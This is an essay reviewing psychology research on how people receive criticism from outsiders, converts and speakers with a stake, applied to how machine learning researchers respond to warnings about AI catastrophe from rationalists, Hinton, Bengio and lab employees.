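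Perceived motives also mattered when the groups were racial. In *The intergroup sensitivity effect among racial groups in the United States* (2023), African American, European American and Latino students all responded worse to criticism of their race from someone of another race than from someone of their own, and a second study found the same effect outside universities. Outsiders' comments seemed less legitimate and constructive, which accounted for the effect. Participants' feelings towards the critic's group did not change it, so people can be defensive about an outsider's criticism even if they don't dislike the outsider's group.

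### Bystanders object too

Hornsey's explanation depends on people protecting their own group. But in *Reactions to internal and external criticism of outgroups*, Sutton, Elder and Douglas (2006) found that British participants also preferred criticism of Australians when it came from an Australian, even though their own group was not being criticised. They proposed that people follow a social convention, roughly that one should criticise only one's own group.

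Adelman and Verkuyten's Dutch participants applied this rule even when it disadvantaged a member of their own group. In the third experiment, the man with the Middle Eastern name was a former refugee. Participants were more willing to let him blame refugees (average 4.66) than to let the Dutch man do so (4.16). If they had only been favouring their own group, they should have been at least as tolerant of the Dutch man.

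Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, tested the two explanations against each other in a large preregistered experiment. They noted that most earlier studies had been too small and had only asked people for their opinions, which required no sacrifice. They predicted that anyone might disapprove of an outsider's criticism, but that only members who cared about the group would make a sacrifice to act on it. Instead, the effect appeared among members of the criticised group but was even larger among bystanders, in both their ratings and their behaviour. People were also more sensitive to criticism of a group they did not belong to than to criticism of their own.

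Earlier experiments, which Thürmer describes in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), show what people give up to punish outside critics. American participants took a hard quiz on European art and then read a comment that Americans were uncultured. They gave up more of their own money to deny the commenter a bonus when the commenter was European than when the commenter was American. In another study, students read a comment that their university was provincial. When the comment came from a rival university, they spent longer replying, insulted the author more often and did worse on another task they had to finish in the same time.

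Thürmer and McCrea (2022), in *Outgroup criticism motivates hostile retribution*, count ten such behavioural experiments with about 1,440 participants in total. They also report that two larger studies, with 1,459 and 828 participants, confirmed the effect. Both were registered reports, which journals agree to publish before the results are known. This avoids the bias towards significant findings that inflates estimates from small experiments.

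Several independent teams have found that people rate critics from outside their group worse than critics from within it. Evidence that people will pay to punish outside critics comes mostly from one team. FORRT's atlas of replications records only one replication of Thürmer and McCrea's *Beyond motivated reasoning* (2018), and it is their own 2021 experiment.

If the convention explains most of the effect, rationalists who attack machine learning would lose standing with politicians and journalists as well as with researchers. But the experiments tested complaints about a group's character or its role in a national dispute, and people may find it acceptable to criticise an industry that could kill them.

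### What makes outside criticism easier to take

In 2008 Hornsey and others tested three ways for critics to make a group less defensive. *They Have a Point* (Ireland, Turner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results. Praising the group first made people less defensive towards both insiders and outsiders, so outsiders still met more defensiveness than insiders did. Outsiders who admitted that their own country had the same fault met less defensiveness. Saying that the criticism applied to only part of the group had no effect.

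Ireland and colleagues then tested praise and admission in criticism of racial groups. They analysed answers from 827 American students, each of whom read an interview with a man who made three criticisms of the student's racial group. The table shows how favourably students judged the comments on a scale from 1 to 7. The scores combine ratings such as fairness, constructiveness and agreement.

| Students | Critic of own race | Critic of another race | Same, but also criticises his own race | Same, but first praises the students' race |
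|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 3.88 | 2.40 | 2.79 | 3.24 |
| European American | 4.16 | 3.67 | 3.56 | 4.36 |
| Latino American | 3.83 | 2.44 | 2.60 | 3.61 |

The basic gap was large for African American and Latino students (*d* = 1.24 and 1.32) and smaller for European Americans (*d* = 0.41). Admitting one's own group's faults did not reliably help with any of the three groups, but praise helped with all three. Ireland and colleagues write in their abstract that praise failed with African Americans, but their figures show a significant gain, from 2.40 to 3.24, which closed less than two thirds of the gap.

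This does not prove that praise removes the outsider's disadvantage, because no insider in the experiment offered praise, and insiders in Hornsey's study gained from it too. Admitting faults in one's own group may have failed because of how Ireland and colleagues tested it. Hornsey's critics admitted that their group shared the fault they were complaining about, whereas these critics listed other faults of their own race. Listing different faults may not suggest common ground the way admitting to the same one does.

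Critics can also say why they are speaking. Rösler, van Nunspeet and Ellemers (2024), in *Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism*, asked 44 Dutch participants to divide money between themselves and charities. Those who kept most of it received a negative judgment, such as "uncooperative", from a supposed insider, who had the same general attitude to sharing, or a supposed outsider, who did not. When the critics gave no reason, participants rated the outsiders' intentions 0.74 points lower than the insiders'. When the critics stated a motive, the gap was 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on how fair the judgments seemed was less clear, and only 15 people were in the condition without a stated motive.

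Knowing the motive had this effect even when the motive was unkind. Some senders said that they wanted to help, and others said that they seemed to be better people than the participant. Participants thought much worse of the boasters, but once they knew a sender's motive, they had little reason to guess it from the sender's group.

Howe, Shepherd and colleagues (2023), in *Expressing Dual Concern in Criticism for Wrongdoing*, argue that criticised people mainly worry that the critic does not care what happens to them, and that praise does not address this worry. They tested messages that kept the full criticism but added concern for the group. For example, a critic could say that focus group participants are often unfair to companies, and that companies also treat participants badly. Members of criticised groups found such messages more persuasive than ones that showed concern only for the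 victims. Howe and colleagues also cite Rösler (2021) for evidence that people take criticism of their morality worse than criticism of their competence.

Other remedies target the audience. Thürmer and McCrea found that people argued back less after thinking about good qualities of their group that were unrelated to the criticism. Rösler and colleagues report that group members can also make an outsider's criticism easier to accept by openly endorsing it, as McCrea and Thürmer found with criticism from a vaccine expert.

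Claiming a shared identity is riskier, because an outsider who says "we" may convince nobody. A foreigner's years in Australia did not help, and a member with weak ties to the group lost the usual advantage of membership. Howe and colleagues emphasise whether listeners think the critic is invested in the group, which a critic can show without claiming to belong.

Better ratings do not always lead to action. Ireland and colleagues asked students how willing they were to do something about the faults described, such as volunteering with an organisation against drug abuse. The critic's race made no difference to their willingness, even though it had strongly affected how they rated the comments. Ireland and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Rabinovich and Morton, in which outsiders raised people's intentions to protect the environment more than insiders did, especially when the outsiders blamed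 the group's values. Criticism from an outsider can make people want to repair the group's image. But Rösler and colleagues report that employees act less often on an outsider's criticism. In another experiment cited by Ireland and colleagues, meat eaters' criticism of eating meat made people more interested in sustainable behaviour than a vegan's did.

### Outsiders who criticise machine learning

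Nobody appears to have tested the intergroup sensitivity effect on machine learning researchers. Ireland and colleagues list studies on nationality, religion, race and subcultures within an organisation. Thürmer, Reichert and colleagues noted in *Intergroup Sensitivity Across Cultures* that a systematic comparison between cultures was missing. Researchers are used to strangers reviewing their work, which might make them more tolerant of outside criticism or only better at answering it.

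If AI researchers respond like other groups, a rationalist who says that the field is reckless will face more suspicion than a colleague who says the same. Learning more about machine learning would help the rationalist only if researchers mainly doubt the critic's knowledge. If they mainly doubt the critic's motives, they will ask whether the critic wants publicity or donations, or dislikes the field.

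Such doubts are sometimes correct. Someone who wants nobody to build more capable systems can't honestly promise that the criticism will help the field flourish. That critic could still express concern for the researchers themselves, who would also die in a catastrophe, or say that safety researchers don't understand how these models work either. The second remark would admit that the critic's own side shares the fault, as in Hornsey's successful experiment.

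Hornsey, de Bruijn and colleagues (2005), in *Keeping it in-house*, found that people thought it less appropriate for members to criticise their group in front of outsiders than within the group. Jacob Coxon's post about the fears of the people who build AI had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* reproduced it, so his former colleagues may have judged him partly by his choice of audience.

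### The reception of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on September 16, 2025. Many researchers reject the view in its subtitle, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* that the book compares AI companies' work to alchemy because they build software they do not understand. Yudkowsky told Albergotti that some people might be turned off, but he thought someone had to say what was happening.

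Albergotti called the two men AI researchers, so a reader of his article might take the book as a warning from inside the field. A machine learning researcher who thinks of them as rationalists would take it as an attack from outside.

Critics who dismiss the book by saying that Yudkowsky and Soares want attention are responding to the pair's motives. The objection that the two have never trained a large model is about their standing, and it can be fair, since experience matters for questions such as whether a training method tends to produce deception. A response to the argument itself might point out a false premise or a step that does not follow.

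The published reviews by Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, and Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, mainly address the book's argument. Collier complained that the book's examples did not quite make sense and that it left premises unexplained. She also commented on the pair's manner, calling the book "marginally less condescending" than their earlier writing. Kraus opened with a 2022 post in which Yudkowsky announced "death with dignity" as his institute's new strategy, but the weakness he names in his title is that the case rests on unsettled questions. Neither wrote as a machine learning researcher, and Collier said she was not the most qualified person to judge the book.

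*No, Seriously, If Anyone Builds It, [Probably] Everyone Dies*, a collection of reactions for and against the book, quotes the computer scientist Bart Selman calling the book essential reading for researchers, among others. McCrea and Thürmer's finding suggests that support from a computer scientist could make other researchers less defensive. But the quotation came from the book's own website, where one would expect only favourable quotations, so it doesn't show how common Selman's opinion was.

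Ian Duncan's hostile history of the rationalist community comes closest to a reply about motive and standing, but Duncan is a software engineer and wrote about the community rather than the book.

A few individual responses can't establish how the field received the book, and a larger collection would still be hard to interpret, because a researcher who distrusts Yudkowsky may express that distrust by finding fault with his reasoning. In Thürmer and McCrea's experiments, people argued back more when the same criticism came from an outsider, so arguing back was a sign of defensiveness. A technically detailed rebuttal could therefore be a fair response to a weak argument or a defensive response to a disliked critic, and readers couldn't tell which from its content alone.

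An experiment could test whether machine learning researchers object to outside criticism because they are defending their field or because they think people should criticise only their own group. Some researchers would read a chapter criticising machine learning, attributed either to Yudkowsky and Soares or to two machine learning researchers, and would rate its arguments and the writers' motives. Others would do the same for a comparable criticism of the rationalist community, attributed to the same two pairs. If researchers were only defending their field, they would be hard on the rationalists' criticism of machine learning but would not mind a colleague criticising the rationalists. If they thought people should criticise only their own group, they would object to both.

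## Converts and people who warn against their own interest

People suspect an outside critic partly because an outsider may have a motive to complain even if the complaint is false. By the same reasoning, a speaker is more credible when she has a reason to keep quiet. If a tobacco company's chemist announces that cigarettes cause cancer, her salary doesn't explain the claim, so the most likely explanation is that she has seen the evidence.

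The psychologist Harold Kelley described this reasoning with two principles. People discount one possible cause of an event when they know of another that could have produced it, and they give a cause more weight when the event happened despite an obstacle. A statement may come from the speaker's character, the situation or the facts. If the speaker's job, income or loyalties would have led them to say it anyway, listeners have less reason to think the facts did.

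Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams showed in 1966 that arguing against one's own interest can help even a speaker few people would trust. In their experiment, a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive, according to a chapter on persuasion in the online magazine Rozenberg Quarterly. Wood's 1978 master's thesis, *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, lists the experiment among several in which speakers argued against expectation. People generally rated such speakers as more honest, expert and impartial than speakers who argued as expected, and changed their opinions more after hearing them.

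### What a speaker knows and what a speaker will say

In 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two reasons to distrust a speaker. Their participants read about a small western town whose main employer was polluting the river. The company could change its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change it gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech supporting the environmental side.

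Some participants learned whether the lawyer had previously worked with industrial or environmental interests. If he had worked with environmentalists, they suspected a knowledge bias, meaning that his past had given him a one-sided view of the issue. Others learned whether his audience was company workers or a mix of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism. If he was addressing environmentalists, they suspected a reporting bias, meaning that he might not be willing to say what he really thought.

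The lawyer persuaded people more when he contradicted either suspicion than when he confirmed it. A lawyer with an environmental past who took the environmental side seemed sincere but biased, while one who told environmentalists what they wanted to hear seemed insincere.

A speaker can therefore escape one suspicion and still face the other. Machine learning researchers may believe an unpaid blogger is sincere but still assume that anyone who had spent fifteen years reading about AI catastrophe would have reached the same conclusion regardless of the evidence.

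Wood then tested whether the effect holds when people already disagree with the speaker. She had 288 women, all psychology students, read two interviews with a student called Jim H. In the first, he was strongly for or against unlimited freedom of speech. In the second, he argued for or against restricting pornography on campus, taking whichever side the reader opposed. A control group read nothing about his background.

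Readers thought Jim less biased, but no more or less sincere, when his view on pornography didn't match his view on free speech. The evidence that he also changed more minds is weak, because the difference was only marginally significant and neither version of Jim was reliably more or less persuasive than the one with no known background. Wood reverses the direction of the difference in one sentence of her results, apparently by mistake, since she reports in her discussion that the speaker with the unexpected view persuaded more.

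Readers also remembered fewer of Jim's arguments when his position was unexpected. Wood suggests that once they had decided he was unbiased, they felt less need to study what he said. Eagly and Chaiken had found the opposite in 1975, with topics that mattered more to their student participants, such as the future job market for undergraduates. A machine learning researcher would probably read a colleague's warning about their field closely, because the topic would matter to them as the job market did to those students.

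An unexpected position can impress people both inside and outside the speaker's group. *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change* (Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, 2019) reviews research suggesting that listeners of any party find a politician more credible when a statement seems to damage the politician's own side.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a speaker's interests should matter. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new kind of AI system is dangerous (all numbers here are invented). A campaigner who has warned about AI for years would warn about this system with probability 0.9 if it were dangerous and 0.6 if it were not. An engineer whose income depends on the system would warn with probability 0.4 if it were dangerous and 0.05 if not.

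If 100 of 1,000 such systems are dangerous, the campaigner warns about 90 of them and 540 of the 900 harmless ones, so 90 of the 630 warnings are correct, or about 14%. The engineer warns about 40 dangerous systems and 45 harmless ones, so 40 of 85 warnings are correct, or about 47%.

| Speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Ratio | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
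|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigner | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% | 3% |
| Engineer | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 47% | 7% |

Although the engineer misses most of the real dangers, a warning from the engineer is much stronger evidence than one from the campaigner. That strength depends on how much more likely the person is to give the warning when the danger is real than when it isn't. But the campaigner's silence should reassure the listener more than the engineer's, because the campaigner rarely stays silent about a real danger.

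A warning is not convincing just because the person giving it has a lot to lose. If a company punished every critic so harshly that an engineer warned with probability 0.09 about a real danger and 0.06 about an imaginary one, the ratio would be 1.5 again, and a warning would raise belief in the danger only to 14%. Having a lot to lose makes a warning more convincing only when it discourages false alarms more than true ones, as it should if people will give up a salary for something they are sure of but not for a vague worry.

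The listener also has to know how many people could have spoken. If a company employs 100 such engineers who judge independently, the expected number of warnings is about 40 if the danger is real and about five if it is not. Five warnings from that company should therefore make a listener less worried. Someone who reads five alarming interviews and never hears from the other 95 engineers is likely to become more worried.

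People correct more for a source's suspected bias when the source is an expert. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) asked people to value used cars from the estimates of examiners who were friends of the buyer, friends of the seller or neutral. The examiner's loyalty affected people's judgments more when the examiner knew more about cars. In Birnbaum and Stegner's model, people adjust an estimate for the bias they suspect, so if a seller's friend values a car at $3,000, the buyer assumes a neutral examiner would have named a lower price. Similarly, a listener who hears an AI engineer put the chance of disaster at 5% might suspect that someone with no stake in the company would put it higher.

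### Did the conversion do the work?

A convert, in the everyday sense rather than Moscovici's, is someone who publicly held one view and now publicly holds the opposite. Converts have to admit a mistake and may lose allies and income, so their old loyalties don't easily explain their new position.

Early experiments suggested that people trust converts for having changed sides. Lyons and colleagues describe a 1973 study by Dutton, in which speakers who had abandoned a comfortable position seemed more trustworthy and changed more opinions than speakers who gave their organisation's official line. In 1975 Levine and Valle found that people rated a reformed alcoholic more favourably than a lifelong teetotaller as a speaker against drinking. Reich and Tormala argued in 2013 that a reversal persuades when the audience attributes it to new information or further thought.

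Lyons and colleagues tested whether a convert persuades through reputation or through argument. They showed 727 American adults one of three videos of Mark Lynas, an environmentalist who had helped lead the movement against genetically modified crops and then came out in favour of them. In the first, Lynas described the benefits of the crops, such as a reduced need for insecticide. In the second, which was about as long, he listed his old beliefs, called them myths and then gave the same benefits. In the third, he also explained that he had noticed he was defending climate science while rejecting the science on crops, and had then read the research.

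Both conversion videos made the arguments seem stronger, by about 0.28 points on a seven-point scale, and viewers who found the arguments stronger were more favourable to the crops. Neither video reliably made Lynas seem more credible, or changed what viewers thought had led him to his opinion. The longer explanation did not make the arguments seem stronger than the short one did. Lyons and colleagues conclude that a conversion story works because people find its arguments stronger.

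The conversion videos may have been more persuasive because they rebutted objections to the crops, rather than because Lynas had changed his mind. They were the only videos in the experiment that did so, and earlier research had found that messages which raise and rebut objections persuade better than one-sided ones. Lyons told the Annenberg Public Policy Center, where he had worked, that presenting old beliefs and then refuting them was more effective than a straightforward argument. A fourth video, with the same rebuttals from a lifelong supporter of the crops, would have shown whether the conversion itself mattered.

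The comparison was also blurred because 54% of the people who saw the plain video thought that Lynas had changed his mind. Viewers rated the arguments after giving their own opinions, so some may have called the arguments strong because they already agreed with them. The effects that Lyons and colleagues estimate add up to a small overall advantage over the plain video, roughly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations.

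Conlin, Kumble and colleagues, in *Re-Routing Persuasion*, found a similar pattern among American adults who had not been vaccinated against COVID-19. Messages from a convert to vaccination improved their attitudes more than one-sided messages did, but did not directly reduce their resistance to getting vaccinated. The researchers' explanation, reported in the University of Kansas's *Study shows narrative conversion messages boost attitudes about COVID vaccinations*, is that readers recognised their own state of mind in the convert, became less sure of their judgment and looked harder at the arguments. That resembles Alvaro and Crano's account of how a group responds to its own dissenters. People who used to agree with a convert can still hear him as a member of their group, even if they regard him as a defector.

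Lynas and the vaccine convert both moved towards accepting a technology that most scientists considered safe. Lyons and colleagues warn that a change in the other direction might affect audiences differently. AI's best-known converts went from building the technology to warning about it.

### How the new side receives a convert

A convert needs the side he joins to welcome him, as well as the side he leaves to listen to him. *Seeking Conversion Versus Advocating Tolerance in the Pursuit of Social Change* (Prislin and Filson, 2009) found that winning people over did less for a group than one might expect. Each of 96 students played a candidate in a mock election and discussed fuel-efficiency standards for cars with five voters, all secretly working with the researchers. Some candidates tried to win the voters over to their own position, and others asked them to tolerate different positions.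 At first, four of the five voters disagreed with the candidate. In half the sessions, two of those four changed sides midway, giving the candidate a majority.

Candidates who had won converts identified with the group less than those who had won tolerance. The measure of identification included how much they liked the group and whether they would want to work with it on a long project. In a second study, Prislin and Filson traced the difference to the expectation, among those who had won converts, that the group would settle later disagreements through conflict.

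This fits the idea that groups distrust new converts, but the evidence is indirect. The candidates rated the whole group, including the two voters who still opposed them, so they may have been cool towards those two and not the converts. In her 2022 review, Prislin instead attributes the mild reaction to people feeling gains less strongly than losses. On this account, a faction that has just become a majority is only mildly pleased, but it should warm to the group if its new position lasts.

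Prislin and two colleagues also found in 2000 that minorities became less tolerant after converting a majority, and objected to positions they had accepted before. If communities that warn about AI do the same as they grow, a researcher who now thinks catastrophe is possible but unlikely may lose standing among former colleagues without being fully accepted by new allies.

### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make current AI possible, left Google in May 2023 at 75. He told the *New York Times* that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He also said that part of him regretted his life's work. He then wrote on Twitter that he had left so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly.

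Neither of the suspicions that Eagly, Wood and Chaiken studied easily explains Hinton's warning. Listeners would expect him to defend neural networks after a career spent building them, and as a Google employee he had a reason to play down the risk. He also praised Google, which made it harder to attribute the warning to a grudge. Resigning was a smaller sacrifice for him than it would have been for a thirty-year-old with a mortgage, since his reputation was secure and he was past the usual retirement age. Regretting his life's work may have been harder for him than resigning.

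The extra weight Hinton's warnings get from being unexpected should also fade with time. In 2022, listeners would have seen him as similar to the engineer in the invented example, but he is now famous for warning about AI, so they expect it of him. A new warning from him is closer to one from the campaigner, though his change of mind in 2023 is still as informative as it was then.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, kept his university post when he changed his mind. He told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that systems like ChatGPT had surprised him. He said that he and other researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and now thought it could arrive within a few years or decades. The next month, he wrote in a blog post that researchers find it hard to accept that work they meant to be useful could do great harm.

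Bengio's account gives the kind of reason that Reich and Tormala think makes a reversal persuasive, because anyone could see what ChatGPT could do. His remarks on psychology also give listeners a reason to discount reassurance from researchers who have not changed their minds, since those researchers would find a warning painful to believe. But LeCun saw the same systems and dismissed the fear of catastrophe. A listener who counts Hinton's and Bengio's views as evidence has to count LeCun's too, just as the listener in the invented example has to count the engineers who stayed silent.

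Rationalists had been writing about the same danger for many years before Hinton and Bengio spoke up. Prislin notes that when a majority adopts a minority's idea, it often forgets where the idea came from, an effect psychologists call social cryptomnesia. Some people who credit Hinton with persuading them may therefore have accepted an argument that outsiders made first. If so, comparing how many people each messenger persuades directly would understate the outsiders' influence.

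### Fears inside the laboratories

Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their companies' strongest unreleased models can be safely released, Mills (2026) reports in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Her sources were more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, and others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told her they feared executives would put profit before safety.

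These employees would be worse off if they got what they ask for, because a company that stops training models needs fewer people to train them. But listeners cannot easily tell how much these employees risked by speaking. The researcher Mills quotes on the danger of being tricked by smarter models is anonymous, and an anonymous speaker who is not identified keeps their job. Anonymity also rules out fame as a motive. Jacob Coxon resigned publicly, so listeners could see what he gave up.

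A sceptic could also suspect a knowledge bias. People who left OpenAI partly over safety concerns founded Anthropic, and the company has attracted others who were worried about AI before they joined. A warning from one of them is less surprising than one from an engineer who joined for the technical work. Mills also does not report what share of the staff disagree, and the two companies employ thousands of people.

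### Is alarm good for business?

Some critics believe AI companies profit from warnings about AI. The machine learning researcher Andrew Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies were stoking fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. On this view, fear leads to licensing rules that established companies can afford but small rivals cannot. Fear also works as publicity, because a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive. Mills's article makes AI seem both dangerous and impressive, since her sources say the unreleased models are far more powerful than the public ones.

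If the critics are right, an engineer's warning is weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose the benefits of raising the alarm increase the engineer's chance of warning about a harmless system from 0.05 to 0.3, and leave the chance of warning about a dangerous one at 0.4. A warning then raises the listener's belief that the system is dangerous from 10% to about 13%, slightly less than the campaigner's warning would.

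The idea that warnings about AI serve a company's interests fits executives better than their employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Such limits would also slow OpenAI's competitors, so they would put the company at less of a disadvantage than slowing down alone. But an employee who accuses executives of putting profit before safety gives the company bad publicity, and one who wants all training to stop is not asking for a rule that protects its market. Hinton's warning is even harder to explain this way, because he no longer worked for Google when he gave it.

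Employees and former employees can have selfish motives. They may own shares that rise with the company's reputation for powerful models, resent a manager, or enjoy the attention of a public resignation. Listeners would need to know a person's motives before deciding how much to discount what that person said.

Actions are harder than statements to dismiss as publicity. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Unlike a statement, a delay sets a company back, but outsiders can't see how long this one lasted or whether the company would have had to wait anyway.

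A selfish motive also does not make a warning false. In the invented example, even a speaker who would warn equally often whether or not the danger was real would leave the listener's belief at 10%, where it started. A warning should lower that belief only if the speaker is more likely to give it when there is no danger, and few critics of the companies would argue that.

Anyone who discounts warnings because of who gains from them has to discount reassurance on the same grounds. A company that wants to release a model has an interest in calling it safe. Ng runs a fund that builds AI start-ups, which would bear much of the burden of strict licensing, so listeners could have predicted his view of the warnings from his business too.

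## Telling shared identity apart from expertise

Geoffrey Hinton is both a machine learning researcher and one of the field's leading experts. If other researchers in the field take his warnings about AI more seriously than a rationalist blogger's, either fact could explain it. When he appears on television, most viewers know he is an expert, but few see him as a member of their own group.

If insiders are persuasive because of their expertise, a rationalist who learned enough machine learning could persuade researchers as well as an insider does, and Hinton should do well with any audience. If they are persuasive because of shared identity, learning machine learning would not help the rationalist, and the public might listen more readily to a politician from their own party than to Hinton. To tell the two explanations apart, a study needs some sources who are experts from outside the audience's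 group and others who belong to the group but know little about the issue.

### When membership bears on the issue

In Natalie Wyer's first study, which party a message came from mattered when the topic was euthanasia but not when it was the length of a degree. Students may have had firmer opinions about one issue than the other, so her second study used a single issue and varied the group. Students in California read an argument for or against offshore oil drilling, attributed to their own party, the opposing party, their own university or another university. In pilot tests, students had expected the parties, but not the universities, to disagree about the environment.

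Among the 196 students Wyer analysed, the university made no difference. Students who read an argument for drilling supported drilling more when the argument came from their own party (4.03 against 3.11 on a scale from 0 to 6, *d* = 0.68). An argument against drilling also worked better when it came from the reader's own party (*d* = 0.63), though this result fell just short of statistical significance. Both effects are less than half the size of those in her first study.

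Parties might seem more expert on drilling than universities. Wyer asked 40 other students, who rated the two about equally credible on the issue, but such a small sample could easily miss a moderate difference. She also did not ask whether students thought their own party knew more about drilling than the opposing party. Her studies therefore suggest when shared identity matters, but they do not hold expertise constant.

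If the same holds for warnings about AI, being a machine learning researcher should count for more when the topic is how training shapes a model than when it is how governments would respond to a disaster.

### Expert advice from a teacher or a stranger

*Being One Of Us* (Rascle, Charrier and colleagues, 2019) reports two French experiments that varied identity and expertise separately. In the first, 129 school pupils threw six sticky balls at a target, and nearly all felt they had failed. A physical education teacher then told each pupil that the result came from things the pupil could change, such as effort or strategy. The teacher was either the pupils' own or a stranger from another school, and said they either were or were not an expert on the task. The pupils then threw again.

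Pupils who heard from their own teacher, as an expert, reduced their total distance from the centre from 105 to 86 centimetres. No other group improved reliably, and Rascle and colleagues concluded that expertise helps only when it comes from an insider. But a significant improvement in one group and no significant improvement in another does not establish that the groups differ. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, describes inferring a difference this way as a common mistake in research on interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. The direct test of whether improvement depended on the combination of identity and expertise was not statistically significant (*p* = .094). The pupils also knew their own teacher personally, which could have helped for reasons unrelated to group membership.

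In the second experiment, one instructor worked with 120 university students who barely knew him or had never met him. He told some that he was from their university and others that he was from a rival one. The students counted the badminton pictures among 80 sports images that flashed past and received a score that exaggerated their mistakes. They then heard the same sort of advice and counted again.

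| Instructor | Average error before advice | Average error after | Improvement in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own university, expert | 44.3% | 13.2% | 31.1 |
| Rival university, not an expert | 49.0% | 22.5% | 26.5 |
| Rival university, expert | 46.3% | 26.8% | 19.4 |
| Own university, not an expert | 38.3% | 21.0% | 17.3 |

This time the combination mattered (*p* = .002), but every group improved, and the outsider who disclaimed expertise came second. Claiming to be an expert seems to have helped the insider and hurt the outsider. Every group received advice, so practice could account for much of the improvement. Students also rated the same man as more of an expert when they thought he was from their own university (69 versus 56 out of 100).

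Rascle and colleagues measured performance rather than opinion. People may try harder for an instructor they identify with without accepting any of his arguments, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about warnings.

### Experts and allies in politics and health

More recent experiments on policy and science suggest that credentials alone have a modest effect. *The effect of source expertise on the persuasiveness and sharing* (Simmonds, Ransom and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16 comparisons of experts and non-experts who made health claims on social media. Experts were more persuasive by 0.20 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.39). That is much less than the 0.87 implied by Wilson and Sherrell's older figure, though results varied widely between studies. *The Effects of Source Cues and Issue Frames During COVID-19* (Case, Eddy and colleagues, 2021) found no difference between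 expert and non-expert sources among 4,686 Americans in May 2020.

Political agreement seems to affect trust more than credentials do. In *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople’s judgments of expertise*, Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026) showed 1,776 people a biography of an invented researcher who had written a book on abortion. The researcher was either a physician with years of relevant work or a mechanical engineer with almost none, and supported abortion rights, opposed them or gave no opinion. According to UC Irvine's *Why we choose the wrong expert on purpose*, agreement had more than twice the effect of credentials. People trusted an engineer who agreed with them as much as a physician whose opinion they did not know. They trusted a physician who disagreed with them no more than they trusted the engineer.

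This is bad news for any dissenter, who by definition disagrees with most of the audience. A machine learning researcher who warns unworried colleagues might lose much of the benefit of their credentials. But abortion divides Americans along political lines, so an opinion on it is also a sign of which side someone is on. An opinion about AI may be a weaker sign.

People also tend to see expertise in those who share their views. In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) had Americans sort coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps", with feedback, and showed them the answers of four supposed earlier participants. Two of these were right 80% of the time and two only 50%. In each pair, one usually agreed with the participant about politics and the other usually disagreed.

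Participants then chose whose answers to see, expecting a bonus for accuracy. In the first experiment, they picked the like-minded guesser more often than the accurate opponent (30% versus 24% of choices) and rated the guesser as more competent (69 versus 63 out of 100). In a repeat, the difference in choices was too small to be reliable, but participants again rated the guesser as more competent.

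Even when an experimenter gives an insider and an outsider identical credentials, the audience may not think them equally expert. In *Perceived COVID-19 risk is attenuated by ingroup trust*, for example, all the sources were vaccine scientists and only their nationality varied. People trusted scientists from their own country more, and those with more trust saw less risk in the vaccine. They may have trusted those scientists' motives more, or thought them better scientists.

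Trusting a source more does not always change people's opinions. In *When wearing a mask is (not) the norm* (2023), 206 Democrats and Republicans read a case for a national mask mandate from a doctor or a layperson of either party. Readers trusted the doctor more, and Republicans trusted a fellow Republican more than a Democrat, but neither credentials nor party changed how they received the message. The experiment was small and had only about a 30% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2. *Well, you're the expert* (Ozer, 2020) reported two experiments in which signs of expertise partly offset partisan bias.

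### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have separately varied the identity and expertise of someone warning about AI. An experiment for machine learning researchers could do this with four invented authors, each with six years of work experience.

| | Expert on the claim | Not an expert on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | Machine learning researcher who tests models for deception | Machine learning researcher who works on translation software |
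| Outsider | Member of a rationalist group who tests models for deception | Member of a rationalist group who writes about charity |

Each author would write either a warning that current training methods produce deceptive models and could end in catastrophe, or an argument that the danger is remote. A control group would read something unrelated. If insiders were more persuasive with both messages, researchers would seem to favour their own group generally. If insiders were more persuasive only with the warning, the reason might be that they were speaking against their own interest.

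Participants would give their opinions before reading, straight after and a month later. They would say how serious they think the risk of catastrophe is and, as in Alvaro and Crano's experiments, answer indirect questions about opinions that a preliminary survey had linked to that one. The delay matters because, as *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment* points out, a source would not be very powerful if its large effect mostly vanished ten minutes after a survey.

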